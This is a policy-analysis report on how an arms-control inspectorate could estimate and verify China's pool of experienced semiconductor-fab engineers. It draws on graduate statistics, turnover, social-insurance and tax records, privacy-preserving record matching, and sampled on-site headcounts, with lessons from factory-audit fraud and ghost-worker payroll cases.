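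Degree numbers are a better guide. Between 2015 and 2019 the government chose 28 universities to run "demonstration" microelectronics schools. JW Insights' *Most Chinese high-education graduates with IC majors turned to work in other industries* (2021) counts 7,410 graduates from these schools in 2020: 511 with doctorates, 3,256 with master's degrees and 3,643 with bachelor's degrees. It reports that 4,612 of them took jobs, but with that figure the destinations add up to 7,860. The correct figure is probably 4,162, which brings the total to 7,410 and matches the 56 percent given in the same sentence.

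Individual universities add few people to the chip workforce. Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits (北京大学集成电路学院) admitted 106 master's and doctoral students in September 2023. According to Tsinghua's brochure, the university has trained more than 4,200 chip specialists since 1956, or about 65 a year, but figures from Simon and China Daily add up to 7,500. The totals probably differ because the sources count different degrees as chip degrees, and national totals are unlikely to be more reliable than those for one well-known university.

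### Design, manufacturing and training lines

Most of these students will never work in a fab. Tsinghua University's *Graduate Admissions* divides the discipline into nanoelectronics, design and manufacturing engineering, and lists a master's track in advanced manufacturing. Of the 67 supervisors on Peking University's list for 2025, 28 work on circuit design or design software, 16 on microsystems such as sensors, and 23 on micro- and nanoelectronics, the field closest to manufacturing. Even those 23 may be inventing new transistors rather than teaching students to keep an etcher stable. Soochow's priorities include chip design, sensors and photonic chips, but not volume production.

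One Peking undergraduate who hoped to become a chip designer told the South China Morning Post that the course on manufacturing technology was 15 or 20 years behind the industry.

Some universities have fabrication lines where students can process wafers. Tsinghua's line has about 1,200 square metres of cleanroom and more than 200 machines. It can carry out the whole process on 4-inch wafers, which have a ninth of the area of 300 mm wafers, and some of its machines accept 8-inch wafers. Thirty technical staff keep it open around the clock for more than 650 users, about 30 percent of them from outside the university. Students can learn there what each step does to a wafer, but not how to keep a process consistent over thousands of wafers.

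Shenzhen University's new line is for advanced packaging and for combining different kinds of chips, so it would train few people for a logic fab. Many other colleges have no line, according to Simon. Time in a company's own fab may be more useful preparation. Tsinghua has arranged placements at chip companies and has had vice-presidents of SMIC and two Chinese memory makers teach its process course. Students on such placements begin gaining experience before they appear in any company's headcount.

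### One graduating class

About 210,000 people graduated in chip-related subjects in 2020, and 28,900 of them (13.77 percent) joined the chip industry. For 2019, JW Insights counted 25,800 who joined, out of about 200,000 graduates, while twice as many went into the internet, computing and communications.

Yuan (2023), in *The latest JW Insights' Talent Report sheds light on a staggering demand*, puts the number of chip graduates at under 30,000 a year, a seventh of the broader figure, which uses the loose term "related".

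It is less certain how many of the graduates who joined the industry went to work in fabs. The South China Morning Post quotes the semiconductor association's breakdown of the 2020 workforce, in which 181,200 people, or 33.5 percent, worked in manufacturing. (The breakdown adds up to 541,000, the same as Simon's national total, so his figure probably comes from the association and describes 2020 rather than 2021.) If new graduates took manufacturing jobs in the same proportion as existing workers, about 9,700 of the class did so. The true number may be lower. An analyst at JW Insights told the newspaper that manufacturing jobs had not become more popular as pay in design rose.

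The table follows the class for five years. The last three rows use assumed shares, except for the 33.5 percent in the middle column.

| Class of 2020 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates in related subjects | 210,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Joined the chip industry | 28,900 | 28,900 | 28,900 |
| Went into manufacturing (20%, 33.5%, 40%) | 5,800 | 9,700 | 11,600 |
| Took process, equipment or yield jobs (30%, 40%, 50%) | 1,700 | 3,900 | 5,800 |
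| Still in those jobs after five years (55%, 65%, 80%) | 950 | 2,500 | 4,600 |

The gap between the low and high results for a single class is about 3,700 people, or thirty times the 120 specialists in the middle estimate of a minimum crew.

The industry also hires people other than new graduates in related subjects. The 135 listed companies in Li's profile increased their combined staff by 17.54 percent in 2021, or about 68,000 people, more than twice the number of related graduates who joined the whole industry in 2020. Some of the rest would have been operators and experienced people from elsewhere, but others were probably graduates in chemistry, materials or mechanical engineering, who often make good process and equipment engineers. The figures for the share of related graduates who join the industry are also getting old. DIGITIMES's *China's AI talent demand spreads into chips, rare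 earths, and new materials* (2026) describes a graduate job market that is moving towards semiconductors and manufacturing. If 20 percent of 210,000 related graduates now joined the industry, it would gain 13,000 more of them a year than in 2020.

Graduates then need three to five years of project experience, according to Wang Pan, who co-founded the chip company Thorsianway. His estimate appears in Yicai Global's *China’s Chip Talent Market Splits as Experience Trumps Degrees* (2026), the English version of 张's article. He was talking about engineers in general, and much of the article concerns design. A wafer takes about three months to make in a fab, so three to five years would cover 12 to 20 complete production cycles. That seems about right for someone who has to run a process step unaided. An equipment engineer on a mature line might need less.

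The delay between graduating and becoming a specialist gives a checker some warning. Undergraduates who entered the new colleges in 2021 finished in 2025, so they will become specialists between about 2028 and 2030. Soochow's first intake won't do so until 2033 at the earliest. A checker who only extrapolated from the pool's recent growth would miss the rise at the end of this decade.

### Too many graduates, too few veterans

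Yicai's October 2026 article describes new graduates struggling to find chip jobs while companies compete for experienced people. 张 interviewed a microelectronics PhD who said companies had cut hiring quotas just as the number of graduates surged. He had taken a job at an internet company. Advertisements asking for five to ten years' experience rose by 26.4 percent in the first nine months of the year, faster than for any other experience level. Those for semiconductor equipment engineers rose by 82.67 percent.

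Doubling the number of graduates therefore adds nobody to the pool if fabs don't hire and train them. The surplus also means that a graduate who never joins a chip company is no reason for suspicion, since about 86 percent of the class of 2020 didn't. A secret employer could recruit from that group without leaving a gap in the known chip workforce. State-owned companies already hire mainly on campus, and Yuan, in *JW Insights releases China’s IC Industry Talents Report 2021-2022*, found that more than 40 percent of students preferred to work for one. An obscure state institute offering jobs to microelectronics graduates would therefore look ordinary.

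Experienced engineers are harder to recruit unnoticed than new graduates. A fab that loses a good etch engineer has to find a replacement in a tight market, and its managers will want to know where the engineer went. If inspectors are allowed to interview those managers, what they learn may be more useful than any national statistic.

### Leaving a company and leaving the industry

Liang reports in *China's semiconductor talent supply faces structural imbalance* that staff turnover in China's chip industry was 20.7 percent in 2021 and 18 percent in 2022. Three quarters of those who left had more than five years' experience. Assuming that such people made up 60 percent of the workforce, their turnover in 2022 was 22.5 percent. At that rate, about 6,500 of the 29,000 specialists in the middle estimate for China would change jobs each year.

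Most specialists who leave an employer stay in the industry. Simon quotes the founder of a training school who complains that people triple their salary by moving through three companies. These moves cancel out in the balance equation only if the checker matches each departure with an arrival. If 2 percent of the matches failed, 130 specialists a year would seem to disappear, slightly more than a minimum crew.

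The foundries' annual headcounts show only the net result of hiring and departures. The headcounts in the table come from Stock Analysis, including its page on Hua Hong, *Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited (FRA:1HH)* (2025).

| Change in employees | SMIC | Hua Hong |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +1,450 | +544 |
| 2021 | +327 | +402 |
| 2022 | +3,938 | +676 |
| 2023 | −1,396 | +103 |
| 2024 | −1,037 | +624 |

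At the industry's turnover rate of 18 percent, SMIC would have lost about 3,900 people in 2023 and hired 2,500. Over 2023 and 2024 together, its workforce shrank by 2,433 while Hua Hong's grew by 727, so even if Hua Hong's growth had come entirely from SMIC, about 1,700 people would be unaccounted for. If 15 percent of them were specialists, those roughly 255 people would be enough for two minimum crews. There is no reason to think they went to an undeclared fab, since many were probably operators and other Chinese fabs were hiring. But a checker with only the companies' reports could not have ruled it out.

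Some engineers leave fabs for chip design, where pay rose 10.4 percent in 2021 and 9.4 percent in 2022 but only 3.1 percent in 2023, according to the Chinese pay-data company 薪智. Liang describes design as close to saturated by then, with fabs and equipment makers still short of people, so the flow may have slowed or even reversed. A process engineer who moves to a design company still knows how to run a furnace, though the knowledge becomes dated, so it would be a mistake to remove such people from the pool after a year.

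The same goes for retirement. It has probably removed few people so far, because the workforce is young. Even at 1 percent a year, it would remove 290 specialists from a pool of 29,000, and some of them could come back. Simon writes that China has hired retired and part-time engineers from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, copying the way South Korea once caught up with Japan. A secret fab could also hire China's own retirees, whom a checker would already have subtracted from the count. Retirees should stay on a register until they have been out of practice too long to matter, and perhaps until they die.

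### People who arrive with experience

Returnees and foreigners can enter the pool without passing through a Chinese college or fab. Of the 2020 graduates from the demonstration schools, 727 (about one in ten) went abroad to study. Any who then worked at a foreign chipmaker could return as trained specialists, but Chinese records might show only that they had left to study. Foreign employers could fill that gap by reporting former staff who moved to China, if local privacy laws allowed it.

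According to Simon, many Taiwanese engineers worked for mainland companies in early 2023, but their number was falling as Taiwan tightened its rules. American controls had also forced US citizens out of advanced Chinese fabs. More Chinese scientists and engineers were returning home, although Simon thought the best of those in the United States were staying. These flows can change direction within a year when a government changes a rule, so an average of past years is a bad forecast.

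Engineers in neighbouring industries could retrain for fab work. Display makers deposit, pattern and etch thin films on glass, much as a fab does on wafers, but with much coarser features. Solar-cell plants use furnaces, deposition and wet cleaning, and most do not need fine lithography. Plants that make power chips, which switch large currents, are the most similar to other chip fabs. Those that use silicon wafers are already fabs and belong in the declaration, but a plant working on silicon carbide might fall outside it.

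An experienced engineer from a display or solar plant would probably need a year or two in a working fab, similar to the estimate for industry newcomers in the American survey that Karsten and Koslosky cite. A checker who had defined the pool as employees of chip companies would miss the move. Including display and solar engineers would close this gap, but the total would be much larger and have a larger error.

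### How the error grows

Suppose that each year 2,500 people in China become specialists and 1,450, or 5 percent, leave the pool of 29,000. If the checker's estimate of each number has a standard deviation of 25 percent, the errors are about 625 and 360 people a year, which combine to about 720.

What happens next depends on whether the errors repeat. The total of the random errors grows with the square root of the number of years, while a persistent error, for instance from always overestimating the share of graduates who choose fabs, grows in proportion to time. If σᵣ is the random part of the yearly error and σₛ the persistent part, the error after n years is

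σ(n) = √(nσᵣ² + n²σₛ²)

The middle column assumes a random part of 600 and a persistent part of 400, which also combine to about 720.

| Years | All random | Mixed | All persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 5 | 1,610 | 2,410 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 2,280 | 4,430 | 7,200 |

In the mixed case, the detection threshold (3.29 standard deviations) is about 7,900 specialists after five years and 14,600 after ten, which is half the original pool. The persistent part of the error accounts for 31 percent of the variance in the first year and 82 percent by the tenth. Tracing a random sample of one graduating class for five years would reduce that part by replacing the assumed shares with measured ones, but collecting more of the same data would not.

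A checker could also survey the whole pool again. If two independent surveys each had an error of 5 percent, or 1,450 people, the change between them would have an error of about 2,050. The error in the yearly records exceeds that in the fifth year. A new survey every four or five years would stop the error from growing, but the error would still be many times larger than a crew.

### Training a crew in the open

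A state that wanted 120 new specialists and expected to keep 65 percent of its trainees for five years would have to recruit about 185 graduates. Over three years, that is about 62 a year, or 0.2 percent of the number who joined the industry in 2020. The number joining rose by about 3,100 between 2019 and 2020, which is fifty times the state's yearly recruitment.

The trainees would need to learn in a fab, which could be a declared one. All 185 would add 0.9 percent to SMIC's workforce, whose yearly change had a standard deviation of about 2,200 people between 2020 and 2024. After four or five years, 120 of them could resign over two years. If SMIC has about 3,000 specialists and they change jobs at the rate estimated above, roughly 685 already leave each year, and another 60 a year would raise that by 9 percent. A state could therefore train most of a hidden crew without an unusual change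 in SMIC's headcount or departures.

The state would still need veterans to start the new line. Suppose it wanted 30 engineers who had already brought up a 7 nm-class process. By the earlier estimate, SMIC's advanced lines employ between 240 and 960 specialists, so 30 would be 3 to 12 percent of them. At the middle figure of 480, about 108 would change jobs in an ordinary year, which is few enough for a checker to trace one by one.

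Both routes are reasons to start a register of names well before an agreement. An engineer who joined SMIC in 2024 and disappears in 2029 would be on a list begun in 2026, but not on one begun in 2030. A crew also takes three to five years to train, so a state expecting limits in 2031 would have to start hiring at about the time of writing. Some of the information is already public, including company headcounts and some graduate destinations. Tsinghua's brochure lists the chip departments of military research units among its postgraduates' destinations.

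Starting early also gives a checker more years of data for judging what is normal. With five yearly figures, the checker can estimate the usual year-to-year variation only to within about 35 percent, and with ten to within about 24 percent.

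## Social-insurance, payroll and tax records

China already keeps most of the data that a register of chip engineers would need. Employers pay social insurance for their staff every month and withhold income tax from salaries, so the authorities can usually trace where someone with an ordinary job has worked. Outsiders see only a total for each company, which is enough to follow an employer's growth, but finding a crew of 120 would require individual records.

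### What companies publish

Every registered company in China files an annual report through the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, a public website. In a 2016 notice, the business regulator, the labour ministry and the statistics bureau added social insurance to these reports. Companies must publish which types of insurance they pay and how many people they insure. They can choose not to publish the pay on which they calculate contributions, the amounts they paid and any arrears.

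This insured headcount is sometimes the only staff figure available. 中盈盛達, a loan-guarantee company in Guangdong, chose not to publish its number of employees in its *2022年度報告*, but it still had to report that it insured 177 people for each of pensions, medical care, unemployment, work injury and maternity.

Commercial services such as Tianyancha copy the filings into searchable databases. Juhe, another data vendor, offers a software interface that returns the social-insurance entries for a given company name or registration number. A checker could query thousands of chip companies this way, as long as China let foreigners use the services.

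The filings are slow to appear. According to a 2026 filing guide from Henan province, companies file each year's report between 1 January and 30 June of the following year. If an engineer left a fab in January 2027, the first headcount to reflect the departure would be the one for the end of 2027, which the company might not file until June 2028.

Officials also check few of them. The market regulator's rules, revised in March 2025, require random inspections of at least 3 percent of companies. If officials inspected exactly 3 percent every year, a company could expect a check about once in 33 years. The rules also allow random draws from a single industry, so a government that wanted reliable figures for chipmakers could order more checks in that industry.

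Pension statistics for a whole city or province can't replace the company filings. The city government of Xinyang (信阳市人民政府, 2021) defines the insured to include retirees and people who have stopped contributing but still have an account, so an engineer who disappeared from paid work would stay in the total.

### Zeku and CXMT

*China's semiconductor sector reels from 10,000 bankruptcies as hiring frenzy collapses* (Liang and Li) uses Tianyancha's data to track Zeku, the chip design subsidiary of the phone maker Oppo. Zeku's companies in Shanghai and Beijing insured more than 1,700 people in 2021, twice as many as in 2020, and more than 2,500 in 2022. (The article gives the 2022 figure as 50 percent higher than in 2019, but that increase matches the 2021 figure.) Anyone with access to the database could have seen the workforce roughly triple in two years.

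After Oppo closed Zeku in 2023, the filings didn't show where its 2,500 employees went, because each new employer reports only a total headcount. Most were designers, who are outside the specialist pool, but the filings also wouldn't show where a fab's workers went if it closed.

For a chipmaker, a better test is to compare the insured headcount with the number of employees. CXMT's draft prospectus (2025) gives both figures for the whole group. CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, with three 300 mm fabs in Hefei and Beijing. The last column shows how many employees had contributions to the housing fund, a compulsory savings scheme.

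| Date | Employees | Insured headcount | Difference | In the housing fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 8,303 | 8,223 | −80 | 7,694 |
| End of 2023 | 9,605 | 9,608 | +3 | 9,202 |
| End of 2024 | 13,858 | 13,901 | +43 | 13,510 |
| June 2025 | 15,300 | 15,378 | +78 | 14,918 |

The insured headcount is always within 1 percent of the number of employees. CXMT attributes the differences partly to timing. It may already have paid for someone who leaves during the month, and a new employee may join after the payment deadline or still be insured through a previous employer. CXMT also attributes the differences to rehired retirees, whom it does not insure, and to foreign and Taiwanese employees.

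These errors partly cancel, so the difference can be small even when the errors are large. At the industry's turnover rate of 18 percent, about 230 people would have left CXMT in June 2025. If the company had already paid for all of them, a surplus of only 78 means it had not insured about 150 of its current employees, more than a minimum crew.

Some of the workers missing from the headcount may be industry veterans. CXMT's general manager was born in 1953, and its vice-president for factory operations is a Singaporean who spent almost 17 years at the American memory maker Micron. The company may well insure both, but they belong to the groups it names as exceptions.

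The housing fund count differs too, at 391 to 529 people below the insured headcount. The same company reported both numbers for the same dates and had no apparent reason to mislead anyone about its size. A checker therefore could not treat a gap of 400 between two registers as a sign of concealment.

Over 2023 and 2024, SMIC's workforce shrank by about 1,700 more people than Hua Hong's grew. CXMT added 5,555 employees in the same two years, more than three times that difference, so it could have hired all 1,700. Headcount totals don't show whether it hired any former SMIC employees.

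A similar comparison for SMIC or Hua Hong would start with finding all their companies, because the public register lists each one separately. CXMT's directors also hold seats at two SMIC companies in Beijing and at two Hua Hong companies in Wuxi whose names differ by one word. CXMT has at least ten subsidiaries. Missing one company would leave its employees out of the count, and an engineer who worked at one subsidiary but was insured through another would be counted at the wrong site.

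### People the headcount misses

Matching a company's own payroll to within 1 percent is easier than counting everyone who works in its fab. The table describes a hypothetical site where 3,000 people work. Chinese rules generally limit agency workers to 10 percent of a company's workforce, and the fab is assumed to use the full allowance. The other shares in the table are also assumptions.

| People working at the fab | Number | Who insures them |
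|---|---|---|
| The fab's own insured employees | 2,520 | The fab |
| Agency workers (10%) | 300 | The agency |
| Resident engineers from equipment makers (5%) | 150 | The equipment maker |
| Foreigners and rehired retirees without cover (1%) | 30 | Nobody, or a foreign scheme |

The fab would report about 2,520 people, 16 percent fewer than work there. The missing agency workers matter little, since most would be operators, but the 150 missing resident engineers alone outnumber a minimum crew. The labour ministry has somewhat better data on agency staff, because companies report them separately from their own employees on a survey form valid until January 2028, along with the total hours everyone worked.

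Employers often break the insurance rules in a way that doesn't change the reported headcount. In 51社保's *中国企业社保白皮书 2020* (2020), a survey by a company that administers insurance for employers, only 31 percent of firms fully complied with the rules on how much pay to count when calculating contributions. A company that underpays contributions for 100 people in this way still reports 100 people.

Skipping contributions altogether changes the social-insurance records. Zhang Yan, a judge at the Supreme People's Court, said some companies did so to cut costs and some workers asked for the money as extra wages, according to China Daily's *SPC clarifies mandatory social insurance payment obligation* (2025). On 1 August 2025 the court issued an interpretation, in force since 1 September, that invalidates any agreement to forgo social insurance. Employees who signed such an agreement can still resign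 over the missing contributions and claim severance pay, according to L&E Global's *Any Agreement to Waive or Not Contribute to Social Insurance is Invalid* (2025).

The duty to contribute was not new, but *China's Top Court Reaffirms Worker Rights in Social Insurance Disputes* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes heated debate in factories and offices, and *New Developments In Labor Law* (Liao, 2026) presents the ruling as a growing risk for employers. If the ruling leads more employers to contribute, insured headcounts will rise without anyone changing jobs. For example, if 5 percent of the 541,000 people in China's chip industry had no insurance and half of them now got it, the filings would show about 13,500 new workers, whom a checker might mistake for entrants to the industry. Large fabs would account for little of this increase if, like CXMT, they already insured nearly everyone.

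Other employers never appear in the public register, because the State Council's 2014 regulation on company information covers only enterprises registered with the business authorities. This leaves out universities, military units and many state research institutes, so the 30 technicians and engineers who run Tsinghua's fabrication line would probably not appear. The regulation also requires a company to get approval from the secrecy or security authorities before it publishes anything involving state secrets or national security, so a secret fab could stay out of the register without breaking Chinese law.

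### Following individuals

An agreement could give the checker monthly records for individuals, showing the employer that paid each person's insurance, the city, the declared pay and the income tax withheld. A simple test of five years' experience would be whether fabs had paid 60 months of contributions for the person.

The checker would use the personnel files of declared fabs to remove operators and office staff from the people who passed that test, since insurance records don't include a person's speciality. Where no file exists, pay could help. Tax records would be a better source for pay than insurance records, because employers often understate pay for insurance and the rules cap the insured amount at three times the local average. The checker would then look up each remaining person's current employer. Those at declared fabs or other verified employers are accounted for. The others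 have either stopped contributing or moved to an employer that needs an explanation.

With exact identity numbers, the checker would lose few people through failed matches, but many people would still be missing from the records for innocent reasons. Liang and Li report that chip start-ups lured process engineers out of fabs and into design, and that many design houses have since closed. An engineer who made that move might now have no insurance record.

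Suppose 3 percent of China's 29,000 specialists, or 870 people, stop contributing or move to an unexplained employer each year, and that 60 of those 870 have joined a secret fab. If the checker investigated 100 of the 870 at random, the sample would almost certainly include some of the 60. If each investigation of a recruit had a 10 percent chance of seeing through the cover story, the chance of exposing at least one recruit would be about 50 percent a year. This estimate assumes that the cover stories fail independently, but a state would probably give many of the recruits the same one.

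A shared cover is also risky because it creates a pattern. If 40 of the 60 moved to three small companies in one city, and between them had experience in lithography, etching and deposition, the group would look odd even if each move looked ordinary. This pattern would not show up in a national total.

Retirees are harder to follow. A retired engineer who joined a secret fab would keep drawing a pension, and the new employer would not need to pay insurance contributions. Tax records might reveal the second income if the employer reported it. Weekend work for a secret fab would leave no trace in insurance or tax records if the fab paid in cash.

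### Matching without names

A state would be reluctant to hand over a list of its best process engineers and their employers, since a rival could use it to recruit them or to choose targets for sanctions. At first, the checker only needs a way to recognise the same person in different records, which doesn't require names.

The obvious method, replacing each identity number with a hash, gives almost no protection because there are too few possible numbers. A hash is a code that a standard formula produces from the number. The same number always gives the same code, so although nobody can run the formula backwards, someone could hash every possible number and look up each code in the results. A Chinese identity number consists of a district code, a date of birth, a three-digit serial number and a check digit calculated from the rest. With about 3,000 districts and 50 years of birth dates, that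 makes about 55 billion possible numbers, which a single graphics card could hash within a minute.

Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this. The state could hold the key, produce the codes and send the checker coded career histories. If one looked suspicious, the checker would ask the state to identify that person. But a state that held the key could also give an engineer a new code halfway through a career, so that one veteran would appear in the records as two people with too little experience to count. It would be safer to keep the key with a neutral body or in a sealed device that both sides had inspected.

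Another method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the people who appear on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. Each side converts every identity number on its list into a large number and raises that to its own secret power. The two sides then swap results, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own power. The order of the powers doesn't change the result. If the starting number is 3 and the secret powers are 2 and 5, both orders give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Real systems use far larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a huge prime, so neither side can work out the original numbers from the results. The final values match only for people on both lists.

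Foreign chipmakers could use this to compare their lists of former employees with China's insurance register. The checker would learn how many of those employees had started work in China, and neither side would reveal anyone else. Both lists would need a common identifier, such as a passport number, but a returning Chinese engineer may have used different documents abroad.

Coded records can still identify people even when the mathematics is sound, because a history with eight years at one Shanghai fab, two at a university and then a move to Hefei may fit only one person. Encryption also does not make the data true, since an engineer whom the state leaves off the list will not match anything.

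### When the inspected state runs the registers

The main objection to relying on these records is that the state under inspection controls them. It could delete a crew's histories, report its members as dead or abroad, or insure them through a shell company. It could also give them new identities, much as the engineers on China's EUV project worked under false names. Central databases make falsifying records easier than paper files did, because a few administrators can change many records at once.

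Defenders of the method can reply that old records are hard to falsify consistently. If an engineer joined SMIC in 2019 and disappears in 2029, SMIC will by then have made about 120 monthly pension payments for this person and reported the salary to the tax office just as often. A city housing fund will have its own account, a university will have a degree record, and patents or conference papers may name the engineer. Various bodies made these records for purposes unrelated to chip inspections, and some copies are abroad. To deny that the engineer ever existed, the state would have to find and change all of them. However, Chinese tax offices now also collect most social-insurance contributions, so the tax and insurance records are not entirely independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

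Published totals do little to reveal whether workers have been deleted from the records. Commercial databases hold copies of old headcounts, but removing 120 people from SMIC's history would change its total by only 0.6 percent, and CXMT's figures differed by up to 1 percent for ordinary reasons.

Copies of individual records would work better, and the checker wouldn't need to be able to read them. At the start of an agreement, the state could add a secret random number to each person's record, hash the result and give the checker the hash. If the state later produced a record with even one month altered, the hash would no longer match. This would expose only changes made after the handover, so the state could still falsify records beforehand. Hashes from before the negotiations would be more useful, but a state has little reason to provide them that early.

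A state can also falsify only its current records and leave the old ones accurate. Old records can establish that someone is an experienced etch engineer, but not where that engineer works now. Registers are therefore better at measuring the opening pool than at verifying current jobs. Measuring the opening pool better would still be a large improvement, since it accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the invented country's balance.

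The simplest deception would be to pad a declared fab's payroll. SMIC, for instance, could keep 120 engineers on that payroll, pay their insurance and tax on time, and send them to work at a secret fab. The insurance, payroll and tax records would all match, and the checker would have to visit the declared fab to discover that the engineers were not there.

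## On-site checks of declared staffing

If a state pads a declared fab's roster with 100 engineers who work elsewhere, the number of engineers unaccounted for falls by 100 and the paperwork shows nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore have to count people even in fabs they already know about.

Padding also distorts the conversion from people to wafers. Suppose a fab starts 60,000 wafers a month with 480 specialists but lists 600. It appears to need 10 specialists per 1,000 monthly wafers instead of 8, so a checker using that ratio would underestimate the hidden output of any given number of missing people by 20 percent. The inflated ratio wouldn't look odd because it is well inside the normal range.

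### From the roster to the person

A headcount starts with a roster of everyone who works at the site, including resident engineers from equipment makers, with each person's job, work area and shift. The fab should hand over the roster, or a hash of it, before inspectors choose any names. Otherwise the fab could delete a missing engineer from the roster after learning that inspectors wanted to see that person.

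Inspectors then compare the roster with the shift pattern. Many fabs divide their shift staff into four crews of similar size, so one crew with twice as many lithography engineers as the others needs an explanation.

Inspectors can next check door records, which show when staff badge in at the entrance and again at the gowning room, where they put on cleanroom suits. A process engineer can spend days at a desk, so a lack of recent gowning entries proves little, but an equipment engineer who hasn't gowned for two months is probably not maintaining machines. Tool log-ins are better evidence. The fab's software records who changed a recipe or took a machine out of service, and each entry should match something that happened to a machine or a batch of wafers. But one person can carry two badges or log in under two names, and Wasil and colleagues list falsified logs among the ways to defeat data-centre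 inspections.

Inspectors have to arrive unannounced, pick names from the declared staff list and ask to see those people. They can compare each face with a photograph taken when the agreement began, then talk to the person for ten minutes. An etch engineer should be able to describe the machine's last fault and say who takes over at the end of the shift, which a clerk standing in for the engineer probably couldn't do.

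Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. Wasil and colleagues also consider regular interviews useful because a determined state might stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own initiative.

### How many people to look for

If r of the N people on a roster never work at the site, a name drawn at random has a chance of 1 − r/N of belonging to someone genuine. The chance that a sample of n names includes at least one absent person is therefore

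1 − (1 − r/N)ⁿ

The table applies this to a roster of 3,000. The last two columns cover the case where half of the absent people have an excuse that inspectors can't disprove, so they use r/2 instead of r.

| Names drawn | 100 absent | 300 absent | 100 absent, half excused | 300 absent, half excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 65% | 15% | 40% |
| 30 | 64% | 96% | 40% | 79% |
| 50 | 82% | 99.5% | 57% | 92% |
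| 90 | 95% | over 99.9% | 78% | 99% |

Excuses for absence matter because most of the staff are away at any moment. Suppose 1,800 of the 3,000 work rotating shifts and 1,200 work weekdays. Each shift post takes nearly five people to staff around the clock, so about 380 shift workers are present at any hour. If 12 percent of the day staff are ill, on leave or travelling, about 1,440 people are on site on a weekday morning. At three in the morning, only the 380 shift workers are there, about one in eight of the roster.

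Inspectors can't reliably detect a padded roster by counting absences. With 12 percent of staff normally away from their scheduled shifts, listing 100 engineers who work elsewhere would raise the rate to about 15 percent. In a sample of 100 people, that means three more absences, which is less than the usual random variation. Inspectors therefore have to trace each absentee, and they have to do it quickly because a sample of 90 would include about three of those 100 engineers. A state could easily fly three people back by the next day.

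Checks work better if inspectors draw names only from staff scheduled to be at work and expect them to appear within the hour. Visits must cover every shift, since a night visit can't show whether engineers listed as day staff actually work at the fab.

Sampling specialists separately saves far more effort. If 100 of the 450 specialists on a roster are false entries, inspectors who draw 12 names at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. A state could make false entries harder to find by spreading them across a longer list. For the same chance of picking one of 120 false entries, inspectors would need to draw 74 names from a list of 3,000 specialists at several fabs, or about 500 from a national list of 20,000.

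A missing person is also weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If 1 percent of genuine entries are out of date, for example because someone resigned last week, a sample of 90 from an honest fab has a 60 percent chance of including at least one outdated entry. Inspectors would need to let the fab produce a resignation letter or a new employer's address, and would need time to check it.

### What auditors find in supplier factories

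Western brands have sent auditors into their suppliers' factories since the 1990s to check wages, hours and workers' ages. The auditors compare payrolls and time sheets with what workers tell them, much as inspectors checking declared staffing would, and factories have learned to prepare for these audits.

In 2005, a study commissioned by Nike found violations of the company's labour code at all 569 factories it covered, which employed more than 300,000 workers. BusinessWeek's *Secrets, Lies, And Sweatshops* (2006) reports that some of them kept two or three sets of books. The Fair Labor Association, a coalition of brands and retailers, made unannounced audits of 88 factories in 18 countries and found an average of 18 violations in each. It thought the real number was higher because managers hid original documents and showed auditors false ones. A compliance manager at one multinational told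 the magazine that the share of Chinese suppliers caught with false payroll records had risen from 46 to 75 percent in four years, though some of the increase could reflect better detection.

The largest body of data comes from a Cornell University study, which judged about 45 percent of 40,458 audits unreliable, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was more than half among the 31,652 audits in China and India, which implies at most about 27 percent elsewhere. The data came from a single auditing company and covered 2011 to 2017, according to the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’*.

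False paperwork is also easy to get. The South China Morning Post's *Bribes, fake factories and forged documents* reports that journalists posing as a factory owner found consultants who sold it, some with software that could create records for a full team of workers in 90 seconds. A state could presumably forge badge logs at least as easily.

Interviews with workers sometimes expose false records. BusinessWeek reports that time sheets at a 650-employee toy factory in Zhongshan showed eight-hour days, but workers in one section told auditors that most of them worked three to five hours more and that the factory kept another set of records. Managers said that a fire had destroyed some of the papers. Interviews have limits too, because factories coach their staff. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022) describes workers who lied because they feared the factory would lose its orders if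 it failed the audit. Engineers in a secret state programme would have stronger reasons to lie.

The choice of auditor affects the results of an audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training, and when the supplier paid for the audit. The true number of violations was unknown, so part of the difference may be that those factories had fewer violations.

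A field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, measured auditors' accuracy more directly, because independent teams repeated their readings. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that auditors under the usual scheme systematically understated pollution. Auditors under a reformed scheme, which in its second year paid a bonus for accuracy, were much more accurate. The state's regulator now assigns auditors at random and has others double-check their work. Fab inspections could use both practices, with the added advantage that a treaty body would pay the inspectors.

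### Ghost workers on public payrolls

Ghost workers, people who draw a salary without doing a job, are closer to padding, and some governments look for them. Nigeria removed 23,846 non-existent workers from its federal payroll in 2016 after matching biometric data and bank verification numbers, according to Public Finance Focus' *Nigerian payroll audit reveals 24,000 “ghost workers”* (2016). Liberia's education ministry vetted and tested its teachers. An outside audit in 2018 confirmed that the ministry had removed 83 percent of 2,046 ghost workers, or about 1,700, according to the Harvard Ministerial Leadership Program's *Creating fiscal space where there is none* (2025).

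An audit can miss ghost workers, or they can reappear on the payroll afterward. Ten years after its large payroll audit, Nigeria found another 908 by following up irregular pension payments (Channels Television, *ICPC Uncovers 908 Ghost Workers, Recovers ₦942m From Payroll*, 2026).

Afghanistan is the best-documented case, and it is discouraging. The United States paid many of the country's soldiers and police, and spent $64.8 million on a personnel system meant to stop commanders from collecting pay for men who didn't exist. When officials began counting only people enrolled in that system, the reported force fell 13 percent, from 314,242 to 272,465, according to The Washington Times (2019). Some of the 41,777 dropped from the count were probably real soldiers who had not yet enrolled.

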